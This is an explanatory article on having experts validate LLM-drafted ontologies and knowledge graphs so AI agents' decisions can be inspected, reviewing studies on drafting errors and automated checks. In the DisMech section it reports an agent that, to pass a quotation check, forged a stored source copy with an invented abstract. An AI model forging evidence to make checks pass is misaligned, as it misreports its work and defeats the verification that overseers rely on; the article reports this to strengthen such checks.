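# Using human-validated knowledge structures to make agentic AI inspectable

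## What a knowledge structure is and why experts should check it

A knowledge structure is an explicit, readable record of the concepts, relations and rules of a field or an organisation. Library classifications and medical coding systems are old examples. Interest in them has grown again because of AI agents, which are language models that take several steps towards a goal, using tools such as databases and search. While a chatbot answers a question about an invoice, an agent can look up the supplier, compare the amounts and send the payment. *Toward Agentic AI-Ready Workflows in Built Environment Organizations* (Ersoz, McHenry and colleagues, 2026) reviews 69 studies relevant to architecture, engineering and construction, and describes agents as systems that plan, keep a memory, call outside tools and act with limited human supervision.

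The people responsible for such an agent will want to know what it assumes. A language model's knowledge of contracts is spread across billions of numerical weights, which nobody can read like a policy manual. If the agent instead consults a readable knowledge structure when it acts, the hope is that people can correct the structure line by line and compare a decision with the lines the agent cites for it. That depends on the structure being correct, and in the approach discussed here, a language model also writes its first version.

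### From taxonomy to knowledge graph

Take an invented company whose agent pays suppliers' invoices, under the rule that it may pay only where a contract is in force.

The simplest structure the company could give its agent is a taxonomy, a hierarchy of kinds in which a cleaning contract is a kind of service contract and a service contract is a kind of contract. An ontology formally states what kinds of things a field contains, how they relate and what rules they obey, so it would also cover how contracts relate to suppliers and invoices. Each formal rule in an ontology is called an axiom, such as the rule that every contract has an expiry date. Some axioms set the domain and range of a relation, meaning the kinds of thing that can be its subject and its object. The relation "authorises payment of" has contracts as its domain and invoices as its range, so software can flag a record that has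 a supplier as the subject.

An ontology describes kinds of things, while a knowledge graph holds facts about particular things. The graph stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "contract 417, has supplier, Harrow Cleaning". A second triple, "invoice 2093, falls under, contract 417", also includes contract 417, so the agent can follow the link from the invoice to the supplier. Ersoz and colleagues see this ability to follow links as the advantage of a graph over a store of documents. In their example, the links lead from a fault in a building to its cause, and then to the system responsible.

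Knowledge engineers, who know the formal language, work on these structures with domain experts, who know the subject matter (in the example, perhaps someone who has spent ten years in the purchasing department). They often begin with competency questions, which are plain-language questions that the finished ontology must be able to answer, such as "Which invoices may we pay today?"

*LLMs as Knowledge Workers* (Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, 2026) describes a large ontology that supports a language-understanding system called OntoAgent. It has about 9,000 concepts, with an average of 16 properties each. A concept inherits every property of the concepts above it, and may add to them, narrow them or block them. Anyone who adds a new concept under "device" therefore doesn't have to restate that devices usually consist of metal, have a usable life and can contain physical objects. The verb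 "bake" points to a concept for preparing food, whose agent must be a human and whose object must be a foodstuff. The entry for "bake" narrows the object to baked goods and adds an oven as the instrument.

Inheritance saves a lot of writing, but a misplaced concept inherits everything its neighbours do, including statements that are false of it.

### An error that only an insider would see

Suppose a language model drafts the company's ontology from its files and puts "framework agreement" under "contract". This is reasonable, since a framework agreement has two parties, signatures, a supplier and an expiry date, and many lawyers would call it a contract. In this company, however, a framework agreement only fixes the prices for orders the company may place later, and a separate order, not the agreement, authorises payment.

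The agent now meets an invoice from Harrow Cleaning that cites framework agreement 12, and it can reason as follows:

1. Every framework agreement is a contract (from the draft ontology).
2. Agreement 12 is a framework agreement, and it is in force until December (from the knowledge graph).
3. So agreement 12 is a contract in force.
4. An invoice that falls under a contract in force may go out for payment (from the company's rule).
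5. So the agent pays, although nobody ordered the work.

The logic is valid. If the agent keeps a trace, a record of the parts of the structure it cites for a decision, the trace will look flawless, and an auditor who does not know the purchasing department's habits will probably approve it.

A check for contradictions would not help either. OntoAgent flags a proposed concept for human review when it conflicts with what it inherits, such as a penguin, a bird that cannot fly, because the exception may be legitimate. The framework agreement is not flagged because it satisfies every axiom about contracts, including the one about the expiry date, and nobody has written down the only fact that would contradict its place in the hierarchy.

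A purchasing manager could fix the draft with a one-line change, either by moving framework agreements out from under contracts or by leaving them there and adding an axiom that no framework agreement authorises a payment. The axiom would also let software detect later entries that conflict with it. But someone has to notice the error first, and nothing in the draft shows where it is.

The example is fictional, but a blog post by the consultancy Thoughtworks gives a similar one. A language model may infer from a company's documents that drivers operate vehicles. It cannot infer from them that this company never puts a driver on an international route without a particular customs clearance, because that rule is unwritten and employees know it or follow it out of habit. Burnham's *Why a semantic layer is pivotal to your AI strategy*, from MIT Sloan, reports on a research briefing that makes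 a similar point from a management perspective. In the briefing, Hippolyte Lefebvre, Christine Legner and Cynthia Beath argue that companies should maintain a "semantic layer" between their data and the people or machines that use it, and that this layer should include exceptions to the standard business rules.

### The knowledge bottleneck

This idea dates back at least to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which drew conclusions from rules that specialists dictated and engineers encoded. People could read the rules to see why a system had reached a conclusion. But each rule took time from both an expert who knew the field and an engineer who knew the notation. The two had to understand each other, and they had to meet again whenever the field changed. This problem is called the knowledge bottleneck. Nirenburg and colleagues recall that researchers tried to reduce this problem with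 machine-readable dictionaries, annotated texts and machine learning, but had only moderate success. Their own ontology took three decades to build, at an average of some 300 concepts a year.

Language models have made knowledge structures faster to write. A model that has read a company's contracts can propose a hierarchy of contract types in minutes, drawing also on its general knowledge of contracts. Nirenburg and colleagues want the model to propose entries for a structure that people can inspect, not to store the knowledge itself, because when a model makes something up, there is no entry that anyone could find and correct. In a first experiment, their language analyser read a short text on changing a fuse aboard ship and flagged six words and two word senses that its dictionary lacked. Claude 4.5 then drafted the missing entries. They hope that language models will let this older, knowledge-based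 kind of AI grow as graphics chips let neural networks grow. One experiment on one short text is far from showing that, which they more or less acknowledge by calling it a first step.

Companies have found that giving an agent access to data does not give it the context it needs to interpret the data. In a review, Ersoz and colleagues graded the construction industry's information sources by how ready they are for agents. Contracts did well on version control but badly on the two criteria that matter most to the invoice agent, which are whether a program can retrieve a specific item and whether the meaning is explicit. These grades are the reviewers' judgement, not a measurement, but they seem plausible because scanned contracts are hard to search. Ordinary work does not produce knowledge structures as a by-product, and the review notes that the research teams built them themselves in the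 demonstrations it covers.

The benefits to firms are hard to demonstrate. Burnham describes how Healthcare IQ, a company that helps hospitals with purchasing, used dictionaries, taxonomies and ontologies to match equivalent products in a catalogue of nearly 6 million medical products from more than 25,000 manufacturers. One hospital might list a product by description and another by an internal code. The company automated 80% of the work of taking on a new hospital, which is evidence of greater efficiency but not of better oversight. The same article cites a 2024 survey of 349 executives, of whom 21% rated their organisation's data curation as somewhat or very well developed. Organisations with better-developed curation were more than three times as likely to report success with valuable data and AI projects. The executives supplied both ratings, so the link may partly reflect a tendency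 to rate everything favourably. It may also partly reflect good management in general.

Many agents keep their own notes, but *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) finds that current agent memories are built for the AI to retrieve from, not for people to validate. Users deal with the AI and never see its memory, so a misreading of "framework agreement" could stay there for months. *Knowledge Cards* (2026) instead proposes a library of items that a domain expert helps to write and that the agent may read but not silently revise.

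Easier drafting shifts the bottleneck to expert review. An ontology the size of OntoAgent's contains about 144,000 property values, and an expert who spent one minute on each would need 2,400 hours, well over a working year. Many of these values are inherited and would not need separate checks, and software can check some of the rest. Experts' time is still the scarce resource, so it matters a great deal how many errors they find per hour.

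### Drafting, validating, using, correcting

A four-step cycle tries to combine drafts by AI agents with expert judgement. First, agents read an organisation's documents and databases and draft all or part of a knowledge structure. Domain experts then validate the draft by accepting, correcting, extending or rejecting what is in it. Other agents consult the approved structure when they act. Finally, the drafting agents use the experts' corrections to improve the next draft. At the invoice company, the purchasing manager's one-line correction would reach every agent that consults the ontology without anyone retraining a model, and the drafting agent could treat it as an example of how the company uses the word "agreement".

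*Enabling Ethical AI* (McGee, Harvey and colleagues, preprint, December 2025) describes this cycle in almost these terms. It is a case study of how people and AI built what it calls an inspectable semantic layer for agents. AI agents proposed candidate structures from diverse data sources. Domain experts validated, corrected and extended them, and their feedback was used to improve later models. The paper reports that the process captured tacit knowledge (what insiders know but never write down), improved the quality and efficiency of responses, and reduced "institutional amnesia", the loss of know-how when people leave. From this it argues that agents should justify their decisions with explicit evidence, not just explain them afterwards.

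The abstract presents all of the benefits as results but quantifies none of them. It reports no comparison, such as with the same agent without the structure, and does not identify the organisation or give the number of experts who took part. Response quality and efficiency could be measured with a set of test questions and a clock. It would be harder to show that the process captured tacit knowledge, which would require a list of things the insiders knew and the documents lacked, and a count of how many of them reached the ontology. The claim about amnesia would also be harder to test, and would take years, since people have to leave first. Based on the abstract alone, the benefits are the authors' account of their own project, and the call for justification is an argument, not a finding. The description of the cycle is more useful than the claims about benefits.

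The lead author also has a commercial stake. In a service definition for public-sector buyers in Britain, Kaiasm (2026) names Liam McGee as a co-founder and offers licences for OntoKai, a tool for building, managing and merging taxonomies and ontologies. One advertised use is to give AI institutional context. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, gave the firm a £350,000 grant towards developing the software. This stake doesn't make the case study wrong, and people who build ontologies for a living are the most likely to know where the work goes wrong, but it is a reason to want figures. The firm's summary of its work for National Highways, which runs England's main roads, likewise gives no figure for one of the benefits it lists, less rework of information.

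The value of this cycle is still an open question. Precision and recall measure the quality of the drafts. Precision is the share of proposed items that are right, and recall is the share of right items that the draft proposed. A draft that contains only true statements but leaves out half the business has high precision and low recall.

Judging whether expert review repairs errors requires both the catch rate, which is the share of wrong items that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct items that the reviewer flags. The catch rate means little on its own, because a purchasing manager who rejected every line of the draft would catch the framework agreement but would also reject every correct line.

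Whether a trace helps people oversee the agent depends on whether the agent actually based its decision on the part of the ontology that the trace cites. An agent may cite a line of the ontology but have decided on other grounds. The invoice company could test this directly by changing the ontology so that framework agreements no longer count as contracts, giving the agent the same invoice again, and checking whether it still pays.

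## How agents draft a knowledge structure

At the invoice company, the model made its error with the framework agreement when it arranged concepts in a hierarchy. Other drafting steps produce other errors, and a reviewer who knows how a draft was made has a better idea of where to look. Most systems go through roughly the same steps. They collect sources, write competency questions, extract concepts, arrange the concepts in a hierarchy, propose relations between them, and attach a justification and a source to what they propose. For example, *Extended NeOn-GPT* (Fathallah, Das and colleagues, 2026) prompts a model in stages that start with requirements and competency questions. Some systems skip a step or start in the middle.

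### Sources and questions

The agent starts from the organisation's existing material, such as contracts, databases or an older ontology. In *Towards Automated Ontology Generation from Unstructured Text*, Talukder, Mridul and Seneviratne (2026) gave a model two synthetic life insurance contracts of about 2,000 words each, one page at a time. This keeps the text within what the model can handle and links each later statement to a page, but the model reads later pages without access to the earlier ones.

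A rule that nobody wrote down will be missing from the draft and from every later step. Models also make up sources. In *LLMs4Life*, Fathallah, Staab and Algergawy (2024) report that a model asked to reuse existing ontologies from memory often named ones that did not exist. They ended up copying examples by hand from a real ontology of the environment.

Next, the model in the insurance study wrote competency questions for each page, together with the answers it expected. For example, one clause defines reinstatement as the process of restoring a lapsed policy, so the model wrote a question about the name of that event, with "Reinstatement" as the answer. It wrote 161 and 149 questions for the two short contracts. The wording of these questions affects what the agent records in the ontology. A question about how long the suicide exclusion lasts leads the agent to record a period with a beginning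 and a length, while a question about when it ends may lead it to record only a date.

Language models are not yet good at drafting competency questions. *A Comparative Study of Competency Question Elicitation Methods from Ontology Requirements* (2025) compares questions from ontology engineers, templates and two language models. Experts rated the models' questions as less suitable, less readable and more complex than the engineers'. The two models' lists barely overlapped, with a mutual coverage of 2.9%. One engineer in particular asked more often about things that the written requirements only implied. At the invoice company, one such question would be whether a framework agreement authorises payment, and anyone who thinks to ask it probably already knows the answer.

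### Concepts and codes

The agent then extracts concepts from the questions. In *LLMs4Life*, a question about which measurement goes with an observation gives the concepts "observation" and "measurement" and the relation "has measurement". Talukder and colleagues use the example of an insurance clause that promises the beneficiary $50,000 when the policyholder dies. Their agent turns the clause into a role (the beneficiary), a policyholder, an event (the payment) and an amount with its currency. A cruder draft might record the amount without the currency, and the ontology would then not show what sum is due.

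Duplicates are a persistent problem at this step. Five language models, acting as judges, scored the insurance ontologies from 1 to 5 on three qualities. Avoiding redundancy always scored lowest, between 1.0 and 2.4. Talukder and colleagues' explanation is that an agent can choose a good pattern for a concept by looking at that concept alone, but to avoid a duplicate it must compare the concept with everything already in the file. The scores come from models judging model output, with one run per method and contract, and the judges agreed least about redundancy. The explanation still seems right, and human reviewers elsewhere complain of the same repetition.

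In some fields, such as medicine, a concept also needs an official code from a large standard vocabulary. Without these codes, a hospital's records are of little use to other hospitals. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) offers a reason why models are bad at supplying the codes. Many vocabularies use deliberately meaningless ones, so a model can only memorise them one by one. GPT-4o gave the right code for 8% of terms in an ontology of human disease traits. But gene symbols resemble the names they stand for, and a model could learn to supply symbols it had not seen in training.

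Newer models still invent codes. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) reports that between 18% and 54% of the medical concept codes that models produced without a lookup tool were invalid. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Everyday laboratory abbreviations, such as "WBC" for white blood cells, were among the phrases most likely to get an invented code. An agent should therefore look up codes, as well as contract and supplier numbers, and never write them from memory.

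### The hierarchy

Funk, Hosemann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Ontology Construction with Language Models*, built concept hierarchies without documents, using GPT-3.5 as the expert. Their program starts from one seed concept, such as "drinks". It asks the model whether the concept has subtypes, then asks for a list of them and a short description of each. It verifies the subtypes with further questions and places each new concept among the existing ones, then repeats these steps for every concept it has added. Because the model's answers vary, the program asks for the list 100 times and follows up only the beginnings of answers that recur often enough.

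The model made several kinds of errors. Short names led it off topic, from trees to apples to iPads. It kept adding adjectives until it produced "Underwater Resource Management Games". It classified fungi as non-flowering plants. It also mistook individual things and parts for subcategories, listing Yale as a type of university and toes as a type of feet. Asking extra questions such as "part or subcategory?" removed many of these errors, though this worked better for individual things than for parts.

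Another example is closer to the framework agreement. GPT-3.5's answers were that hospitals are healthcare facilities, that healthcare facilities are commercial buildings, and that hospitals are not commercial buildings. Each answer is defensible in ordinary English, where "commercial" is used loosely. But in a formal hierarchy a concept inherits from everything above it, so the program overrode the model's last answer and made hospitals commercial buildings.

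Experts don't always agree on the right parent either. In *Ontology Refinement with Embeddings and LLMs* (2026), a system for tidying an ontology of metal casting suggested moving a process for half-solid metal from "high-pressure die casting" to "semisolid casting". One expert gave the suggestion a neutral score and the other a clearly negative one, though it sounds right to an outsider.

### One pipeline in full: linking 33 ontologies

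The remaining steps, proposing relations and justifying them, are the subject of Hayouni, Samuel and Algergawy (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Discovery of Typed Semantic Links for Ontology Network Construction*. Their material is ReproduceMeON, a network of 33 ontologies about reproducible science, covering machine learning, microscopy, computing and experimental workflows. Each ontology already has its concepts and its hierarchy. What they lack is links between one ontology and another, for instance the statement that a dataset provides data for an algorithm. The pipeline has six stages:

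1. Software extracts the statements about kinds of things, such as "a data-processing algorithm is a kind of algorithm", along with any labels and comments.
2. DistilBERT, a small language model, trains on these statements by guessing hidden words. It then turns each concept into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts concepts from similar contexts close together.
3. Software sorts the concepts into clusters, compares them within each cluster and keeps the most similar tenth of the pairs. About 800,000 pairs shrink to 95,000.
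4. GPT-4o receives a pair with the names of the two ontologies, their fields and the similarity score. It names a relation and its direction, assigns it to one of nine types, writes one sentence of justification and cites a publication. It may also answer that there is no relationship.
5. Software translates each link into roles, such as "provider" and "consumer".
6. People judge a sample of the links.

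The nine link types include functional (one thing enables or requires another), instrumental (a tool serves a method), hierarchical, causal and part–whole. Early prompts produced vague relations such as "is related to", so Hayouni and colleagues banned them. "Enables" was then the most common relation, at 23% of the sampled links. In the worked example, "Activity" from a microscopy ontology enables "Objective" from a computing ontology. It is unclear what would make this link false or how an agent could use it.

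Two knowledge engineers on the ReproduceMeON project judged whether the links were valid. Both had experience in the fields the project covers, but they were not outsiders to the project. One judged all 429 links and accepted 344, a precision of 80.19%. The other judged 274 of them, leaving out the 155 from microscopy. They agreed on all but 26 of these 274 links (90.5%). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.723. It is lower than the raw figure because two people who both accept most links will often agree by chance.

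Hayouni and colleagues also report a precision of 91.49% for links about which the main annotator felt certain, but they warn that easy cases raise this number. They divided 344 valid links by 376 certain verdicts, so the figure is correct only if the annotator felt certain about all 344. The 80% figure is safer to use.

Links within one field were valid 84.58% of the time, compared with 75.25% for links between fields. GPT-4o often linked machine-learning concepts such as "training" and "optimization" to microscopy procedures described with the same words in a different sense. Instrumental links had the lowest precision, 65.22%, because the model confused things that people use for a task with the task itself. Causal and comparative links were all valid, but there were few of them.

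If GPT-4o proposed a link for only half of the 95,000 candidates and its precision stayed near 80%, it would add more than 9,000 false links to the network. A current model may well do better, but Hayouni and colleagues leave that comparison for future work.

#### Why similarity could not do the job

The similarity filter at stage 3 saved a lot of work, but similarity did not distinguish the valid links from the invalid ones. Hayouni and colleagues tested five similarity measures on the 429 judged links. For each measure they calculated the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen valid link scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. The AUCs were between 0.485 and 0.511, and chance would give 0.5.

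One reason is that every pair had already passed a similarity filter, so the pairs differed little in similarity. A more basic reason is that two concepts get the same similarity score whatever the relation between them. "Algorithm requires dataset" and "dataset requires algorithm" score the same, though the experts probably want at most one of them.

The paper attributes the precision to GPT-4o's reasoning about roles and context, but its test doesn't quite show this. The test covers only links that GPT-4o had already proposed, so it shows that similarity cannot find GPT-4o's mistakes. Experts would also have to judge pairs that GPT-4o rejected to measure how well it separates good pairs from bad ones. A second comparison adds little. The pipeline scores 0.890 on a combined measure of precision and recall, and the best similarity method scores 0.581. However, the comparison includes 500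 random pairs that it treats as rejected by the pipeline, and it sets the pipeline's recall at 100% by construction. The 0.890 then follows from the 80% precision by arithmetic.

#### Why nobody knows the recall

Measuring recall would require a list of all true links between these ontologies, which nobody has. To make one, an expert would have to judge about 800,000 pairs, which would take more than 13,000 hours at a minute each. The filter removed some 705,000 pairs before they reached GPT-4o. Some of these were surely valid, since a microscope produces files even though microscopes and file formats have little in common as concepts. Judging a random sample of the discarded pairs would have given at least a rough estimate of recall.

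#### Fluent justifications

Each link came with a one-sentence justification, which should help a reviewer. Hayouni and colleagues tested whether it does by giving the justifications to another language model, one trained to classify whether a text supports a claim. The average score was 0.976 for justifications of valid links and 0.970 for those of invalid links. The model's verdicts agreed with the experts' no better than chance.

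This test is limited because a sentence that merely restates a false claim will also "support" it, and human readers who know the field may notice things that this model cannot. Still, the result shows that GPT-4o's explanations read about as smoothly for its wrong links as for its correct ones, so a reviewer who accepts a link because its explanation reads well is not checking whether the link is valid. The prompt also asked for a citation for each link, but the annotators recorded only whether the link was valid and how certain they were. Machine-written definitions need the same caution. *From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions* (2026) treats such definitions of biomedical terms as drafts that still have to fit the ontology, however much they resemble the curated ones.

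### Drafting from competency questions

Hayouni and colleagues could measure how much of the draft was right but not how much was missing. When an agent drafts an ontology from a fixed list of competency questions, anyone can find some of the omissions by checking which questions the ontology fails to answer.

*Ontology Generation using Large Language Models* (Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of drafting a knowledge structure. The "Memoryless CQbyCQ" method gives the model one question at a time, with a short story for context, and merges the pieces at the end. The model never sees its earlier output, since long inputs seem to distract it. The "Ontogenia" method shows the model its earlier output and standard design patterns, then has it interpret the question, draft, explain and test its own work step by step.

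Two experienced knowledge engineers, who had no part in generating the ontologies, marked them as they would students' coursework. The ontologies modelled a theatre, a hospital and a music scenario, with 15 questions for each. When OpenAI's o1-preview used Ontogenia, the engineers found its modelling adequate for all the theatre and hospital questions and 96% of the music questions. With the memoryless method, the same model reached 90% for music and 73% for the other two. Llama 3.1, an open model, scored between 60% and 86%. The engineers' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.61, somewhat lower than in the ReproduceMeON study.

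These scores measure how many questions an ontology can answer, so they can't be compared directly with the 80% precision. An ontology can answer every question and still contain superfluous elements, which aren't false but which someone has to read. In o1-preview's Ontogenia drafts, between 29% and 55% of the relations between things weren't needed for any question. Lippolis and colleagues also describe models producing duplicates, such as "employed since" and "employment start date" for a question that needed only one of them.

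All the files also had wrong domains or ranges, which can lead software to false conclusions. Suppose the invoice company's draft gives the relation "has supplier" two domains, contract and invoice, intending to say that either may have a supplier. In OWL, the standard ontology language, both domains apply together, so software will conclude that anything with a supplier is both a contract and an invoice. A scan of the three scenarios found 23 cases of multiple domains or ranges in GPT-4's memoryless drafts, and only one in o1-preview's.

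Some of this has since improved. In *OntoExtend* (Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 and o1-preview extended existing ontologies, and were given the 20 most relevant existing elements with each question. All 39 questions could be answered from the resulting ontologies, and fewer than 2% of the new elements were superfluous, compared with about 30% in the earlier work. The newer model may explain only part of this improvement, because extending an ontology is easier than building one from nothing, and o1-preview, which was used in both studies, also improved.

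Six ontology engineers rated the extensions, and their scores depended more on the questions than on the model. For an ontology at the engineering company Bosch, domain experts and engineers had in effect done part of the drafting by writing narrow questions that already settled how to model things, and the raters wanted only minor changes. For a public project on the circular economy, the questions were open, and the raters wanted moderate revision (changes to roughly 11–25% of a fragment). GPT-5 often left out domains and ranges in that project.

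### A larger model and a larger draft

Hayouni and colleagues had knowledge engineers judge the results, as did Lippolis and colleagues. In *Specific Domain Ontology Construction Using Large Language Models*, Soares and Wassermann (2026) used subject experts instead. Five academics from oceanography and related fields reviewed 20 hierarchies of coastal ecosystems, ten from GPT-3.5 and ten from the larger GPT-4. They drafted the hierarchies in 2024 with Funk and colleagues' program, so the absolute quality is weak evidence of what current models can do, but the comparison between a brief model and a verbose one is still useful.

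GPT-4's hierarchies had up to 99 concepts and GPT-3.5's no more than 36. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), GPT-4 scored 1.57 for coverage and GPT-3.5 scored 2.46. But GPT-4 also included more unnecessary concepts, and GPT-3.5 did better on precision and on the size and depth of the hierarchy. The specialists' overall grades were nearly the same, at 2.82 for GPT-4 and 2.85 for GPT-3.5. The specialists complained of singular and plural forms listed as separate concepts, invented terms, confusing groupings and uneven detail, with some branches superficial and others far too detailed. The hierarchies were messier at deeper levels.

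All five specialists graded each GPT-3.5 hierarchy, but only two graded each GPT-4 hierarchy, because the larger GPT-4 drafts took more than twice as long to review, even with a shortened form. Having fewer graders weakens the comparison, but the longer review time also shows how over-complete drafts add to reviewers' work.

The drafts also varied from run to run and with capitalization. GPT-4 produced 62 concepts for "Coastal ecosystems" in one run and 94 in the next. GPT-3.5 produced 18 and 20, but only 5 when "coastal" had a lowercase c. An expert who approves a draft is therefore approving one of many the model might have written.

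### A tool that keeps its own log

Companies now offer drafting as a product. For example, NVIDIA's Auto Ontology builds ontologies from a firm's metadata, according to *AutoOntologyBench* (2026). MASEO, a smaller open tool from the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, has public documentation. Its makers claim full automation "from a list of CQs [competency questions] to a validated ontology". One agent writes the draft, and three others fix the problems that software checkers report. "Validated" here means that the draft has passed those checks; no person has approved it. The makers also claim that every entity carries a permanent log of which agent made each change and which question or error prompted it.

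Such a log would be valuable to a reviewer, but in the developers' own example it did not reveal that one statement had no source. *MASEO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows the concept "player" through an ontology of video games. The drafting agent created the concept from three questions about players' friends, partners and games, and logged all three as its source. It also declared that a player is a kind of game, which none of the questions supports. The log explained the concept but had no separate entry for this axiom, so the false statement appeared next to three genuine sources. A repair agent later removed the statement, but only because it contradicted another one in the draft, that nothing can be both a player and a game.

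Li and colleagues tested the tool with DeepSeek-V3.2 on three sets of questions. Experts could trace all 5 questions in the smallest set to some part of the ontology, but only 17 of 28 in the next and 37 of 68 in the largest. The developers attribute the drop to questions that converge on the same concept. This explains little, since the log can list several questions for one concept, as it did for "player". It seems more likely that some questions went unanswered or were lost from the log. The developers acknowledge that a repair can delete a concept and disconnect the question that led to it without warning.

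The drafts also lacked a hierarchy of concepts. The experts' video game ontology has 24 statements that one concept is a kind of another, while MASEO's has none. MASEO's does have 15 statements pairing a relation with its reverse, such as "plays game" and "is played by", which an agent added because a checker requested them. More complex rules, such as the rule that a player has exactly one username, went into the file as comments that software cannot apply. A rule that every contract has exactly one expiry date would presumably also become a comment.

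### Errors a reviewer should expect

The error rates in these studies come from different tasks and models, and nobody should add them up. The kinds of error recur across most of them, however. They differ in what a reviewer needs in order to notice them:

| Error | Example at the invoice company | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No rule about separate orders | Knowledge of what ought to be there |
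| Plausible but wrong parent | Framework agreement under "contract" | Knowledge of how the company uses the term |
| Single thing or part as a kind | "Contract 417" or "signature page" as a type of contract | A careful reading of the line |
| Wrong relation or direction | "Invoice authorises contract" | A careful reading and knowledge of the process |
| Wrong domain or range | "Has supplier" with two domains | An idea of what software will infer |
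| Duplicate or superfluous element | "Supplier" and "vendor" as two concepts | A view of the whole structure |
| Uneven detail | Forty kinds of cleaning contract, one kind of loan | A view of the whole structure |
| Invented code or source | A contract number that is in no register | A lookup |
| Fluent but false justification | A smooth explanation of why an agreement permits payment | The source itself, or independent knowledge |

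Omissions are the hardest errors to deal with. A reviewer who works through a draft line by line can at least come across every other error in the table, but an omission doesn't appear on any line. The catch rate doesn't count omissions either, so a reviewer could catch every wrong item in the draft and still approve an ontology that lacks the rule about separate orders.

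## What software and language models can check before an expert looks

Many errors in a machine-made draft break a written rule, and a program can find those in seconds. Drafting systems therefore often run automatic checks before a person reads anything. This gives a purchasing manager, for example, more time for errors that only a purchasing manager would notice, instead of a morning spent finding contract numbers that don't exist. Some developers also want a language model to do part or all of the expert's review.

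### From syntax to sources

The weakest check is whether the file follows the syntax of its formal language. Other programs can open a file that passes, but its content may still be nonsense. The next check is to look each identifier up in the list it should come from. This finds an invented medical code or a contract number that is in no register, but not a real contract number attached to the wrong supplier.

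A reasoner is a program that works out what follows from the axioms, so it can find contradictions between statements that are far apart in the file. A reasoner called HermiT exposed the false statement about players and games in MASEO's draft by reporting that the concept "player" was unsatisfiable, meaning that nothing could be a player. This kind of report shows that statements conflict but not which one is false, and MASEO's developers have also seen the repair agent restore consistency by deleting a valid statement.

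Reasoners are little help in finding missing data. If every contract must have an expiry date and contract 417 has none on record, a reasoner will infer that the date exists instead of reporting the gap. Ontology languages are designed to treat missing facts as unknown, not false. Developers find gaps by writing templates called "shapes" in SHACL (the Shapes Constraint Language). Software then reports every record that doesn't fit its template.

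*Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (Beer, Klochko and d'Aquin, 2026) describes a graph of 49 machine-learning models that predict the properties of materials. One SHACL constraint requires every pretraining run to have at least one dataset, and the draft entry for one model, AlchemBERT, had none. After the SHACL check found the gap, a second language model consulted the original sources and added a dataset, and the entry passed. The entry would also have satisfied this constraint with the wrong dataset because, as Beer and colleagues point out, passing shows only that the graph meets its written constraints.

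Pitfall scanners look for modelling habits that often cause problems, even in drafts with no inconsistencies. María Poveda-Villalón and colleagues catalogued 41 pitfalls, and a scanner called OOPS! checks drafts against the catalogue. Software can detect 33 of them, such as a relation without a stated inverse, while the other 8 need human judgement.

One of those eight involves the words "some" and "only". Suppose an ontology defines a Margherita as a pizza that has some tomato and some mozzarella. A pizza with tomato, mozzarella and ham also fits that definition. If the definition instead says that a Margherita has only tomato or mozzarella as toppings, a pizza with no toppings fits, because none of its toppings breaks the rule. A correct definition needs both conditions. But each condition alone is grammatical and consistent, and might be right for another dish, so a scanner can't detect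 that one is missing without information about what the modeller meant.

Finally, if the drafting agent must support each statement with a quotation, a program can search for the quotation in the cited document. Of these checks, this one comes closest to testing whether a statement is true.

### Disease curation at the Monarch Initiative

The Monarch Initiative, which publishes open biomedical data, combines several of these checks in DisMech, a knowledge base of disease mechanisms. It covers more than 1,600 disorders, and agents (Claude Code and Codex) draft a substantial share of it. *Agentic Biomedical Curation*, an unfinished paper from 2026, describes the system.

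Where a recognised vocabulary exists, the agent must choose from it. A symptom has to come from a particular branch of a standard ontology of human symptoms or from a standard list of diseases, a cell type from an ontology of cells, and a gene from the official list of gene names. Three checks then run in order, none of which uses a language model:

1. The first compares the entry with DisMech's template: whether the required fields are there and hold the right kind of value. The developers say that this catches the most errors, because agents often have the right idea in the wrong format.
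2. The second looks up each code and compares the name beside it with the official name. The code HP:0001324 exists, so a simple lookup would accept it. But if the agent has labelled it "Hypotonia" (low muscle tone), the check fails, because the official name is "Muscle weakness". The mismatch shows that the agent meant one thing and recorded another.
3. The third searches for each quotation, character by character, in a stored copy of the cited source. A paraphrase fails. So, occasionally, does a genuine quotation with an odd space in it, which the developers accept as the price of a clear yes or no.

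In one incident, an agent had to add a symptom and cite a paper for it. The third check rejected its quotation because it was not in the stored text. The agent had been instructed to "resolve the validation failure", so it forged a stored copy with an invented abstract that contained the quotation. All three checks then passed. The project now forbids agents to edit these copies and scans them for signs of forgery, but it doesn't yet compare their text with the originals, so a well-made forgery could still pass.

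A real quotation from a real but irrelevant paper also passes. To catch such errors, DisMech relies on comments from a language model and on human reviewers, and the paper reports that both have occasionally failed. Some routine weekly updates can enter the database without human approval once they pass the required checks.

The developers argue that experts should spend their time writing the checks, because reviewers who can't keep up with an agent end up approving entries they haven't verified. For example, when agents kept classifying animal studies as evidence about human patients, the team tightened the rules in the template. The argument is a good one for errors that recur, but how many errors each check catches is still unknown. The developers plan to measure this by planting one known error at a time in valid entries, but so far the paper's claims rest on their experience.

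DisMech also has the advantage of official medical lists of symptoms, cells and genes, which specialists have maintained for years. The invoice company has no official list of what counts as a contract in its purchasing department, and the draft ontology is supposed to become that list.

### How the framework agreement gets through

The draft's error, that a framework agreement is a kind of contract and so can authorise payment, passes every one of these checks:

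| Check | Why the error passes |
|---|---|
| Syntax | "Framework agreement is a kind of contract" is a well-formed statement |
| Identifiers | Both concepts exist, and agreement 12 is in the company's register |
| Reasoner | No axiom rules out that a framework agreement is a contract |
| SHACL | Agreement 12 has the supplier, signatures and expiry date that every contract needs |
| Pitfall scan | Placing one kind of document under another is ordinary modelling |
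| Quotation | The files may well contain the words "this framework agreement is a contract between" |

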